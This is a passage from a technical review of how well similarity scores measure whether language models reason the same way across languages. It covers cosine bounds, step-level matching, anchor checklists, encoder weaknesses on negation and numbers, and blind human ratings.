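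Scoring all pairs needs no reference, and Sun and colleagues define their overall measure this way. It takes more work because each pair needs its own calibration, and seven languages give 21 pairs while 12 give 66. Bajpai and Chakraborty use both designs. They score the growing prefixes against English, but for the 100 openings sampled within a language, they average over all 4,950 pairs per question. This average measures how much the openings vary, but not whether any of them is a good start.

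### Two traces can match the reference and not each other

Suppose a Spanish trace and a Hindi trace each have a cosine of 0.8 with the English trace. To see what this implies about Spanish and Hindi, scale all three vectors to length 1 and call the English one r. We can then split each of the other two into a part along r and a part at right angles to it:

$$x=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,\qquad y=0.8\,r+0.6\,v$$

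Here u and v have length 1 and are at right angles to r. (The factor is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.) They represent how the Spanish and Hindi vectors depart from the English one. Multiplying out gives

$$\cos(x,y)=0.64+0.36\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between u and v. If Spanish and Hindi depart from English in exactly the same way, their cosine with each other is 1. If their departures have nothing in common it is 0.64, and if they go in opposite directions it is 0.28. The two reference scores are 0.8 in every case.

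The general result is known. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, wanted to speed up searches through large collections of vectors. Schubert showed that if two vectors have cosines a and b with a third, their cosine with each other satisfies

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\;\cos(x,y)\;\le\;ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

These limits are tight, so without further information we can't narrow the range. When a and b are equal, the upper limit is always 1 and the lower limit falls quickly:

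| Cosine of each trace with the reference | Lowest possible cosine between the two | Cosine if their departures are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

To be sure that two traces have a cosine of at least 0.8 with each other, we would need each to have a cosine of about 0.95 with the reference. We also can't infer from low reference scores whether two traces agree with each other. Two traces that each score 0.3 against English could be identical, for example because both use the same alternative method. If two traces have different reference scores, their vectors must differ. Traces that score 0.9 and 0.6, for example, have a cosine of between 0.19 and 0.89 with each other.

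The limits are less extreme for the average over many traces, because their departures from the reference can't all point away from one another. The sum of the departure vectors cannot have a negative squared length, so the average cosine between departures is at least −1/(n − 1) for n traces. If each trace has a cosine of 0.8 with the reference, the average over all pairs of traces is therefore at least 0.64 − 0.36/(n − 1). For six languages scored against English, this minimum is 0.57. A single pair among the six could still be at 0.28, which is within the range of averages that LaBSE gives for unrelated sentences. Scoring the remaining pairs would show how often real traces come near the lower limit.

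This geometry applies to H and to Bajpai and Chakraborty's prefix scores, which are cosines between single vectors. S is not a cosine, and it gives even less assurance that two traces similar to the reference are similar to each other. Suppose a reference has ten distinct steps, and one trace contains only the first five while another contains only the last five. Every step in each trace has a perfect match in the reference, but only half of the reference steps have a match in that trace, so S is 0.67 for both. The two traces have no steps in common, so their S with each other is 0.

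### What an average hides

An average similarity of 0.85 can come from ten steps that each score 0.85 against their best match, or from nine that score 0.94 and one that scores 0.04. In the second case, the poorly matched step may be the one the argument depends on. For example, a solution could state the same data, formula and units in both languages and differ only in which quantity goes into the formula.

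In a short trace, a high enough average rules out a step with no match. If a trace has n steps with an average score of m, and the maximum score is 1, the lowest step scores at least 1 − n(1 − m). In a five-step trace that averages 0.85, no step can score below 0.25. With seven or more steps at that average, one could score 0. Published averages are lower. Across Sun and colleagues' six models and three datasets, mean S lies between 0.502 and 0.629, and at those levels even a three-step trace can contain a step with no match.

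Sun and colleagues edited one trace by hand, which gives a sense of how different changes affect the average. The English trace is about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop. A direct Chinese translation has an S of 0.827.

| Change to the Chinese trace | S | H |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct translation) | 0.827 | 0.851 |
| One historical comparison left out | 0.746 | 0.848 |
| Some steps merged | 0.723 | 0.826 |
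| Same content divided unevenly | 0.631 | 0.825 |

Leaving out part of the argument lowered S less than merging steps or dividing the same content differently, two changes most readers would consider harmless. This is one short example, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that we can't tell from the size of a drop in S whether content is missing.

The average also doesn't show where in the trace the steps match poorly. In 31,277 trace pairs with English on one side, Sun and colleagues found that the final English step had a mean best match of 0.504, against 0.546 for the steps between the first and the last. When both traces had the same number of steps, the gap was wider (0.515 against 0.573). All these pairs reach the same correct answer, and the final step normally states it, so the low match probably has more to do with wording and length than with disagreement. On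 two of the three datasets, the gap was much smaller when the final step was long. On SciBench, the match rises from 0.546 in the first fifth of the trace to 0.600 in the middle, then falls to 0.494 in the last fifth, a pattern that an average of 0.56 doesn't show.

#### Averages over samples, languages and questions

Suppose a model's 100 sampled openings to a question are split evenly between two methods, and two openings have a similarity of 1 if they share a method and 0.2 if they don't. The average over all 4,950 pairs is 0.60. A second model whose 100 openings all have a similarity of 0.6 to one another would have the same average, even though the first model switches between two fixed methods and the second varies a little every time.

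With several languages, the result also depends on the reference. Suppose six of seven languages have an S of 0.9 with one another, and the seventh has 0.2 with each of them.

| Reference | Average |
|---|---|
| One of the six similar languages | 0.78 |
| The seventh language | 0.20 |
| None (all 21 pairs) | 0.70 |

The same set of traces looks fairly good if the seventh language is Hindi and the reference is English, but terrible if the seventh language is English. None of the three averages shows that a single language is responsible. Claude Opus 4.6's results are far less extreme. Its average on SciBench ranges only from 0.598 with Arabic as the reference to 0.630 with Spanish, across all seven choices of reference. The choice therefore hardly affects this model's average, although it can still matter a great deal for a single question.

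An average over questions depends on which questions are included. Sun and colleagues keep a pair of traces only if both reach the correct answer and a second model judges them valid. On SciBench, this leaves 362 of the 500 questions for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 268 for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Qwen3-32B has the highest average S in the study (0.629, against 0.611 for Claude Opus 4.6). It may reason more consistently, but its 268 questions are also likely to be easier. A fair comparison of the two models would average S over only the questions that both sets contain.

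#### Repeated steps and long traces

Best-match scoring lets several steps share one counterpart, so it misses some failures. Suppose a Swahili trace contains all five steps of the English trace and then repeats the last one twenty times. Every step in each trace has a perfect match in the other, so S is 1. The order score τ would fall, but it also falls when steps are merged harmlessly.

A single vague step can also match every English step. If a one-step trace has a similarity of 0.6 to each of five English steps, S is 0.6, about the level Sun and colleagues report for normal traces. In their test of this kind, where several English steps mapped to one broad Chinese step, S was lower, at 0.433, but H was still 0.811.

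The upward bias from choosing the best match also grows with length, because longer traces offer more candidates. Suppose the similarities between unrelated steps are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4. With one candidate, the average match is 0.20. If the candidates are independent, the best of four averages 0.32 and the best of 19 averages 0.38. Two long unrelated traces would therefore score higher than two short ones, which might raise the scores of languages in which the model writes more.

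Differences in the number of steps seem to have little effect on mean S. When Sun and colleagues kept only the pairs with equal step counts, it rose by 0.003 to 0.023, depending on the model and dataset. This check doesn't exclude pairs whose traces have the same number of steps but divide the work differently, as the Hindi and Russian traces about gas pressure do.

### Counting required steps instead

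*Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces similarity scores with a checklist. Its method, the Directed Acyclic Trace Graph (DATG), records which mathematical results a solution establishes and which earlier results each one depends on, then checks whether a trace in another language contains them.

For each problem, Qwen3.6-Plus, a commercial model, writes five English solutions. GPT-5.4 turns each solution into a graph. Every node is a checkable statement, called an anchor, such as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. An arrow goes from one anchor to another only if the second depends on the first, so two independent facts can appear in either order. GPT-5.4 then reads the trace under test and labels each anchor as correctly established, attempted, wrong or missing. Three scores follow:

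- Committed anchor recall (CAR) is the share of anchors that the trace correctly establishes.
- Path monotonic fidelity (PMF) is the share of arrows for which the trace establishes both anchors, with the earlier one no later than the one that depends on it.
- Harmful action rate (HAR) is the share of relevant mathematical moves that do damage, such as wrong arithmetic, use of the wrong quantity or pointless repetition. Errors that the trace corrects don't count.

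The software scores the trace against all five graphs and keeps the best match, choosing first by CAR.

One Swahili trace in the study shows the kind of error a reference path can detect. The problem starts with 1,000 items and places a quarter of them, 250, which leaves 750. The next operation takes a third of the remainder. The trace gets 1,000 and 250 right but never computes 750, and takes a third of 250 instead. If we simplify the problem to four anchors (1,000, 250, 750, and the final amount), the trace establishes two of them, so CAR is 0.5. Of the four arrows between anchors (1,000 to 250, 1,000 to 750, 250 to 750, and 750 to the final amount), only the first has both ends in place, so PMF is 0.25. A sentence encoder would probably see little difference between "a third of 250" and "a third of 750".

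In the main experiment, the question stays in English and only the language of the trace changes, so poor understanding of a Swahili question can't explain a bad Swahili trace. Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models in 12 languages on PolyMath, a multilingual set of math problems, with 125 problems at each of three levels of difficulty. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the medium level:

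| Language of the trace | Correct answers | CAR | PMF | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Chinese | 49.6% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| French | 43.2% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Bengali | 16.0% | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Telugu | 4.0% | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The Swahili traces lack most of the solution, which is a much more specific finding than a low similarity to English. The same model answered 25.6% of Swahili questions correctly when its trace was in English. Chinese traces cover the anchors as well as English ones do, so references written in English don't automatically put other languages at a disadvantage. However, a language detector classed only 84% of these Chinese traces as purely Chinese, so English passages may have helped a little. PMF adds less than it seems to, because an arrow counts only if the trace establishes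 both of its ends. When CAR is 0.12, PMF must be very low too.

Across all languages other than English, CAR averaged 0.91 for traces with correct answers and 0.36 for those with incorrect ones. On the hardest problems, correct traces scored only 0.79. These traces got the right answer without about a fifth of the "required" anchors, so some anchors evidently weren't required. The model may have left some steps unwritten, or used a route that none of the five references contained. GPT-5.4 is instructed to leave anchors unmatched if a trace reaches the answer by another path, so a valid method missing from the references scores low, just as it would against a single English trace.

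The protection the five references give depends on how much they differ. Zhang and colleagues scored each reference solution against the graphs of the other four and kept the best match, which gave an average CAR of 0.98. They take this as a sign that the references share a sound mathematical core while allowing for different paths. But the figure would be just as high if all five solutions used the same method, which is a real possibility because one model wrote them all.

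#### How far to trust the graph

Two annotators checked 240 cases in French, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu and judged 97.5% of the anchors and 96.5% of the arrows valid. The automatic CAR differed from the human-checked value by 0.049 on average, and the annotators confirmed 146 of the 162 moves that GPT-5.4 had flagged as harmful. The results were weakest for French, where the average error in PMF was 0.118 and only 65% of the flagged moves were harmful. Errors in single traces partly cancel in an average over 125 problems, but a gap like the one between English and French in the table (0.68 and 0.61) is still too small to mean much, while the drop in Swahili is far larger than any such error.

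DATG also averages. CAR weights every anchor equally, so a trace missing one of ten anchors scores 0.9 whether that anchor is a detail or the key idea. PMF is a little better in this respect. If the ten anchors form a single chain, leaving out one in the middle breaks two of the nine arrows and lowers PMF to 0.78. But leaving out the last anchor, which holds the answer, breaks only one arrow and lowers PMF to 0.89.

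The method offers a diagnosis that researchers can act on. Zhang and colleagues saw that many bad traces repeat themselves, so they made the software stop Qwen3-4B and try again when its recent text became repetitive. Average accuracy in Swahili and Telugu on medium problems rose from 6.4% to 22.0%, and average CAR from 0.18 to 0.30. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from Swahili, which rose from 4.8% to 35.2%, while Telugu rose only from 8.0% to 8.8%.

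DATG is expensive to run. The 375 problems need five graphs each, or 1,875 in total. Running three models in 12 languages produces 13,500 traces, and a commercial model has to align each trace with five graphs, which makes 67,500 alignments. S needs only a sentence encoder, and Sun and colleagues ran one version with an encoder small enough for an ordinary processor. Zhang and colleagues advise against using DATG as a routine measure. They also stress that it doesn't verify proofs, because PMF checks whether results appear in a workable order, not whether each result follows from the earlier ones.

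The method also relies on an agreed list of steps, which is easiest to get in mathematics, where an anchor is an equation or a value. For the question about sandals in snow, someone would have to decide whether a good answer needs to mention thick socks, winter boots, or only the cold. Reasonable people would write different lists, so the score would depend on whose list the researchers used.

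## Tests of whether the scores track reasoning

A useful similarity score should fall when the reasoning changes and stay about the same when only the presentation changes. Researchers can check this by altering a trace in a known way and scoring it again, or by asking people to read both traces. Sun and colleagues did both, and others have run similar checks on related scores with less encouraging results.

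### Altering one trace on purpose

For the five-step English trace about Aristotle and the laptop, the table adds τ and the remaining Chinese versions to the scores given earlier.

| Chinese version | S | τ | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.827 | 0.960 | 0.851 |
| Steps in reverse order | 0.857 | −0.964 | 0.834 |
| One historical comparison left out | 0.746 | 0.884 | 0.848 |
| Some steps merged | 0.723 | 0.891 | 0.826 |
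| Same content divided unevenly | 0.631 | 0.839 | 0.825 |
| Several steps matched to one broad step | 0.433 | 0.000 | 0.811 |
| Dates replaced by general historical claims | 0.366 | 0.643 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated reasoning, same final "no" | 0.035 | 0.495 | 0.346 |

Most of the scores changed as intended. Reversing the steps lowered τ from 0.960 to −0.964 but left S high. Replacing the date comparisons with general claims on the same topic more than halved S.

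H changes little when content is missing. Leaving out a step lowered it by 0.003, while reversing the steps, which removes nothing, lowered it by 0.017. With the date comparisons removed, H was still 0.779. In the main experiment, average H for real trace pairs ranged from 0.770 to 0.857, so a typical value could come from either a direct translation or a trace that has lost its specific argument.

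S also has some noise. It ignores order, so the reversed version should have scored the same as the direct translation, but it scored 0.030 higher, presumably because the Chinese sentences weren't worded identically in the two versions. Leaving out a step lowered S by 0.081, less than three times that difference, so a small drop in S on a single pair of traces is weak evidence that anything is missing.

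The unrelated text in the last row has a higher τ than the average for real trace pairs in any of the 18 model-dataset combinations (0.307 to 0.470), so τ means very little when S is near zero. In the broad-step version, τ drops to 0 only because of ties.

All eight versions come from one short trace, and whoever wrote them knew how each score should change. The exercise shows that S can change when content is missing and τ can change when the order changes, but we can't infer from it how often real traces differ in those ways.

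### Changing the encoder

S and τ depend on the encoder's vectors, so a different encoder could change the result. Sun and colleagues repeated the calculation on Claude Opus 4.6's traces with BGE-M3 and MiniLM in place of LaBSE, and estimated new floors and ceilings for each encoder.

For their main finding, Sun and colleagues took the quarter of trace pairs with the highest H within each language pair and measured what share fell outside the top quarter on S. The share would be 0% if the two scores ranked the pairs identically, and about 75% if the scores were unrelated. With LaBSE it was between 52.1% and 67.3% across all 18 combinations of model and dataset, so a high H is only a weak sign of a high S. Differences in trace length don't seem to explain this result. When Sun and colleagues kept only pairs with equal numbers of steps, the share rose in seven of the 18 cases and fell in 11,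 ranging from 49.5% to 71.0%.

The table gives the results for each encoder. We calculated the averages of S from the published gaps between H and S.

| Dataset | Mean S, LaBSE | Mean S, BGE-M3 | Mean S, MiniLM | High-H pairs outside top quarter on S, LaBSE | Same, BGE-M3 | Same, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.598 | 0.586 | 0.707 | 55.5% | 50.1% | 58.7% |
| MMLU-ProX | 0.569 | 0.556 | 0.666 | 59.1% | 52.2% | 57.9% |
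| SciBench | 0.611 | 0.582 | 0.649 | 65.5% | 60.9% | 62.1% |

The rank finding holds, with shares between 50.1% and 65.5%. The BGE-M3 column is the most useful check because H also uses BGE-M3, so the column tests whether H and S disagree only because they come from different encoders. Using the same encoder for both lowers the average share from 60.0% to 54.4%, so the choice of encoder explains a little of the disagreement, but most of it remains.

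The levels of S change with the encoder. On the same StrategyQA traces, the average is 0.11 higher with MiniLM than with LaBSE. SciBench has the highest average of the datasets with LaBSE and the lowest with MiniLM, so a statement such as "the model reasons most consistently on science problems" could be true with one encoder and false with another.

The rankings of individual questions also change. The rank correlation between LaBSE's scores and another encoder's ranges from 0.70 to 0.91 for S and from 0.67 to 0.88 for τ. (Rerunning LaBSE itself through the new code gave 0.96 for S.) Agreement on S is lowest on StrategyQA, which has the shortest traces. A percentage can therefore stay stable while some of the trace pairs that make it up change.

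Even rankings within one language pair should use scores from a single encoder. Averages from two studies that used different encoders can't be compared, since the same traces could average 0.60 with one encoder and 0.70 with the other.

This test covered one model. It also can't reveal a mistake that all three encoders make.

### Negation and changed numbers

A similarity score might fail to reflect a "not" or a wrong number, even though a line of reasoning often depends on such small changes to a sentence.

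In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested software that approves two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity is high enough. One such check, from a system in real use, was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning, but it missed all 56 altered instructions. One alteration changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the cosine was 0.96. The check did worst when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed, and was closer to chance on plain negation.

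Frias found that encoders' apparent failure to detect reversals is partly an artefact of how people build the test. A writer usually reverses an instruction by changing a word or two, but changes nearly every word to restate it faithfully. In Frias's texts, the typical reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the typical faithful restatement about 0.06. Any encoder that is sensitive to wording will therefore do badly on the test. In 13 of 18 such tests, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful restatement did.

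Frias then built a balanced set, in which reversals and restatements came in both close and distant wordings. The test measured the probability that a pair with the same meaning scores higher than a pair with opposite meanings, so 0.5 is chance. This probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across nine encoder set-ups. When reversals were compared only with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. A good encoder's scores therefore reflect reversals, but they also reflect wording, and the best cut-off differed by a median of 0.26 between closely and distantly worded pairs. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain.

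The problem probably also arises between traces in different languages, even though they share few words. If a Spanish sentence translates an English one closely but adds a "no", every other word still has its counterpart, so literal translation would cause the same difficulty as shared wording. This is an inference, because Frias's published examples are in English.

Other evidence on negation is more limited. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives one example with SONAR, a multilingual encoder. Two long sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars, which differed by only two words, had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in encoders that match images with text, adding "not" to a phrase moved its vector by about 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The vectors therefore contained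 information about negation, but the similarity score reflected it poorly. Sentence encoders may behave differently.

None of these tests used LaBSE, which supplies the step similarities for S. The nearest evidence comes from an older paper, *Retrofitting Multilingual Sentence Embeddings with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2022), which reports LaBSE's results on PAWS-X, a set of sentence pairs in several languages. The two sentences in each pair share most of their words but may or may not mean the same thing. With two possible answers, LaBSE averaged 58.3%, while LASER, an earlier multilingual encoder, averaged 70.8%. LaBSE is good at finding translations but evidently not at noticing small changes in meaning.

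#### Numbers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers could be "Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Alice owns a 5% stake". An encoder succeeded if the right answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question. Accuracy averaged 54% across all encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, compared with 50% for guessing.

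Encoders built from large language models did a little better than the others (56% against 51%). The best result was 74.2%, for numbers such as 0.8. The average for four-digit whole numbers was 50.0%. An English encoder related to the MiniLM encoder that Sun and colleagues used scored between 49.0% and 52.5% in every format.

This task is harder than comparing traces, which requires an encoder to register that 250 and 750 are different numbers but not to work out that 20 is more than 15. An encoder could therefore fail this task and still register different numbers. However, registering them isn't sufficient for comparing traces. *MOLDCAST* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to find contradictions that registers different numbers but ignores their size, so it treats "about 1,200" as equally incompatible with "1,250" and "9,000".

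Traces contain many harmless differences of that kind. In the gas-pressure problem discussed earlier, the Hindi trace has 3.4213 bar and 3.377 atmospheres, while the Russian one has 3.4212 and 3.376, only because of rounding. A good comparison has to be unaffected by these differences and still detect when a model takes a third of 250 instead of a third of 750.

One proposed remedy is to use an entailment model instead of cosine similarity. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* also proposes checking calculations symbolically before the entailment model compares the claims, which should handle many of the numerical cases. Frias's results suggest that entailment models may be less reliable for the verbal cases. One such model separated faithful from altered instructions fairly well on one set of texts (0.83, where 0.5 is chance) but scored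 only 0.53 on a second set from a separate writing session.

### Similar traces with opposite conclusions

Over a whole trace, these small insensitivities can add up to a high score for two texts that disagree. Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured this in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, using factual questions about obscure subjects. Eight model set-ups, some of them the same model with extended thinking on or off, answered the questions while shown a document that contained a wrong answer. One prompt presented the document as a new source after the model had already given an answer. The other told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

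In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning and computed one cosine similarity for each pair of traces.

| Pair of traces | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

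The pairs with opposite answers were 96% as similar as the pairs with the same answer. If we subtract the similarity of unrelated questions, as calibration would, the figure is 95%. The difference is statistically detectable, but far too small for us to tell from one score whether the conclusions agree.

One question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the document wrongly called him a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Both traces describe him as a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. The traces differ only in the last part, and their cosine similarity is 0.916.

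The score should be high here, because it measures shared content and the traces contain mostly the same facts. But a high score doesn't mean that the traces support the same conclusion.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were exceptions. When GPT-4o's answer changed, the similarity of its traces fell by 0.132. Under one prompt the traces included specific facts, such as a place of birth, and under the other they included a statement that the model had no specific knowledge. Gemini writes separate thinking text before its reply to the user. On the pairs with opposite answers, the similarity of the thinking text was 0.139 lower than that of the visible explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such gap. These comparisons used only 12 pairs for GPT-4o, 13 for Gemini and seven for Claude.

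Jeripity Venkata's score is a whole-trace cosine, so it resembles H more than S. A step-level score would include a separate value for the final step, but in a five-step trace, a final step with no match lowers the average by only 0.2, and by much less if the encoder gives "this fits what I know" and "this does not fit what I know" similar embeddings. Sun and colleagues avoid the worst case by keeping only correct answers. Anyone applying the scores to unchecked answers would have to compare the answers separately.

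### The same method in different words

Two traces can also reach the same correct answer by different methods. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether common scores can detect this in mathematics. They collected 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 competition problems, and asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees whether the two solutions used the same approach. Approaches counted as different if they used different tools (such as algebra or geometry), set up the problem differently, or took a different viewpoint. Each pair got two independent labels, which agreed 80% of the time.

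Cosine distance between the solutions and a simple count of shared two-word sequences both often disagreed with the human labels. Lee and colleagues found two reasons. First, correct solutions to the same problem have a lot in common whatever the method, because they restate the same conditions, use the same notation and end in the same way. The measure of shared words was 61% on the median problem, and both scores were worse at detecting different approaches on problems where it was higher. Second, rewording can make solutions that use the same method look different. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the method, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These local changes pushed two solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches.

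For a larger test, they had GPT-5.2 sort solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, and disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs where both annotators had given the same label. They then checked whether five scores could tell which of two sets of solutions contained more approaches. All five did reasonably well when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much worse when the sets had two and three approaches, or three and four.

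One of the five was Ju and colleagues' step-level distance, which compares summaries of the steps. On single pairs of solutions, it did no better than counting shared two-word sequences. Plain cosine distance was the worst of the three, which fits Ju and colleagues' own test, where matching steps beat comparing full-text embeddings. Step matching seems better than a weak baseline but still not reliable for identifying a method.

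Lee and colleagues didn't test S, but both problems they describe should affect it. Traces in two languages restate the same question, which raises S whether or not they use the same method. They also differ in phrasing, which lowers it. Calibration only partly corrects for this, because its ceiling comes from translations of single sentences, and two independently written explanations of the same method will usually differ more than a sentence and its translation do. An S of 0.55 could therefore mean that the traces use different methods, or that they use the same method and explain it in different styles.

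Training makes the gap between wording and method easier to see. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to solve mathematics problems. Before training, 16 correct solutions to a problem covered 2.30 distinct approaches on average. After training that rewarded only correct answers, they covered 1.71. Adding a reward for solutions with distant embeddings, which should have preserved the variety, gave 1.69. Another method rewarded differences in wording. Wording did become more varied late in training, but 81% of that gain came from greater variation among solutions that shared an approach.

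### Blind readers

The most direct evidence for S comes from people who read both traces. Sun and colleagues gave bilingual volunteers 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish trace pairs, all by Claude Opus 4.6 and all with correct answers. At least two volunteers independently rated the reasoning in each pair as the same, partially different or substantially different, without seeing any scores. Sun and colleagues chose the pairs so that both H and S varied over their normal range, because a score that barely varied could have looked useless for that reason alone.

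The table gives rank correlations between each score and the raters' judgements. Rater agreement is measured with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| τ | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| H | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Rater agreement (α) | 0.41 | 0.58 |

S and τ track the judgements to some extent, but H doesn't. The difference between S and H is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007 in both studies). If "same" counts as 2 and "substantially different" as 0, the English–Spanish pairs in the lowest third on S averaged 0.92, those in the middle third 1.28 and those in the highest third 1.65. When the pairs were grouped by H instead, the averages were similar across the thirds, at 1.31, 1.24 and 1.30.

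A correlation of about 0.4 is modest, and it supports claims about groups of traces much better than claims about a single pair. For English–Spanish, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.62, so the true relationship could be fairly weak or quite strong. Some of the weakness comes from the raters, who often disagreed. Sun and colleagues estimate that with perfectly reliable ratings the correlations would be 0.47 and 0.49.

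The rating guide may also have increased the agreement between S and the raters. It instructed raters to choose "partially different" when a step on one side was missing or merged on the other. Merging steps also lowers S, so some of the agreement may come from a shared assumption that how a trace divides its work into steps is part of the reasoning. A reader who cares only about the argument might rate the same pairs differently.

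Sun and colleagues also asked what kind of difference the raters saw. For pairs in the lowest third on S, the English–Chinese raters marked missing content most often (48%), then step size (30%), order (21%) and wording (11%). Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that S doesn't merely measure wording. The form makes that hard to establish, because raters had to label a pair as "same" if only the wording differed, and then skipped the question about the kind of difference. Pairs with a low S purely because of their phrasing would therefore not show up in these percentages. Lee and colleagues' findings in mathematics are a reason to test that possibility separately.

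#### A language model as the judge

A simpler method would be to ask a strong language model whether two traces reason in the same way. Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 on an initial round of English–Chinese ratings, using the same guide as the human raters. Its judgements correlated with the human ones at 0.24, compared with 0.42 for S on the same items. The model never chose "substantially different". For one multiple-choice question, it rated two traces as the same although one ruled out every incorrect option and the second went straight to the answer, a difference the human raters considered substantial.

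The evidence that S is better than the model judge is weak. The confidence intervals overlap, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They report comparing 60 pairs, but the published significance levels and agreement rates fit 45 pairs much better, so some pairs may be missing. By another measure, the model judge was close to the humans, agreeing with individual raters 58% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 63% of the time.

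GPT-5.2 looked much better in Lee and colleagues' study, but its task was easier. It only had to judge whether two solutions used the same mathematical approach, and Lee and colleagues had refined its instructions on a separate set of examples. They also chose problems with clearly different solution methods. A model judge can probably do well on a narrow, precisely defined question, but "is this the same reasoning?" is broad and vague.

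The human evidence for S consists of ratings of 120 trace pairs from one model. Each pair included an English trace, and the raters were volunteers from the researchers' own networks. Sun and colleagues have not compared S with readers' judgements for the other five models, or for language pairs without English, such as Hindi and Vietnamese.

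## What comparisons across languages have found

Sun and colleagues gave six models 500 questions from each of StrategyQA, MMLU-ProX and SciBench. The models were two versions of Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), two of Qwen3 (32B and 235B), GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered every question in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, using greedy decoding. The researchers then removed wrong answers and questions where a judge model flagged the reasoning as flawed, which left about 115,000 pairs of traces.

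The table gives the lowest and highest model averages on each benchmark. The last column is the share of pairs in the top quarter on H that are not in the top quarter on S.

| Benchmark | H | S | τ | High-H pairs outside top quarter on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.793–0.857 | 0.515–0.598 | 0.307–0.418 | 52.1–60.2% |
| MMLU-ProX | 0.787–0.800 | 0.513–0.569 | 0.348–0.469 | 53.9–66.0% |
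| SciBench | 0.770–0.796 | 0.502–0.629 | 0.321–0.470 | 61.5–67.3% |

An S of about 0.55 is well below the 0.827 for the direct translation in the Aristotle example. It falls between the scores for the version that divided the same content unevenly and the version that replaced several steps with a single broad one, so these models evidently don't write the same solution in all seven languages.

No model is the most consistent on every benchmark and score. Qwen3-32B has the highest S on SciBench and the lowest on the other two benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest H on StrategyQA but the second-lowest S.

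### What the rank result means

Suppose a model has 100 pairs of English and Hindi traces on one benchmark, and we pick the 25 with the highest H and the 25 with the highest S. At the average rate in Sun and colleagues' study, only ten pairs would be in both groups, and three of the high-H pairs would be among the 25 with the lowest S. If H and S were unrelated, we would expect about six in each case.

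The percentages in the table are less dramatic than they sound, because even two fairly good measurements of the same thing put some different items in the top quarter. If two scores have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.8, about a third of the top quarter on one is outside the top quarter on the other. With a correlation of 0.3, the share is about 62%. The average rank correlation between H and S is between 0.21 and 0.45, depending on the model and benchmark, so the rank result mostly reflects the weak relationship between the two scores. Two English traces show a similar mismatch, so the result isn't specific to comparisons across languages.

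Sun and colleagues conclude that whole-trace similarity overstates consistency. The rank result alone is not enough to support this conclusion, because it is symmetrical. Both groups contain 25 pairs, so if 15 high-H pairs are missing from the high-S group, 15 high-S pairs are also missing from the high-H group. The evidence favouring S is that blind readers' judgements tracked S and not H.

Subtracting S from H is an unreliable way to show overstatement because the gap doesn't behave like a distance. The average gap is between 0.152 and 0.327. In the Aristotle example, it is 0.024 for the direct translation, 0.413 for the version with general claims instead of dates, and 0.311 for the unrelated text about corporate governance. Read as distances, these values would place the unrelated text closer to the original than the version that kept the topic. This happens because H and S have different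 zero points, and both are low for unrelated text. The gap also changes with the encoder used for the steps, because S does.

### Whether the order differs

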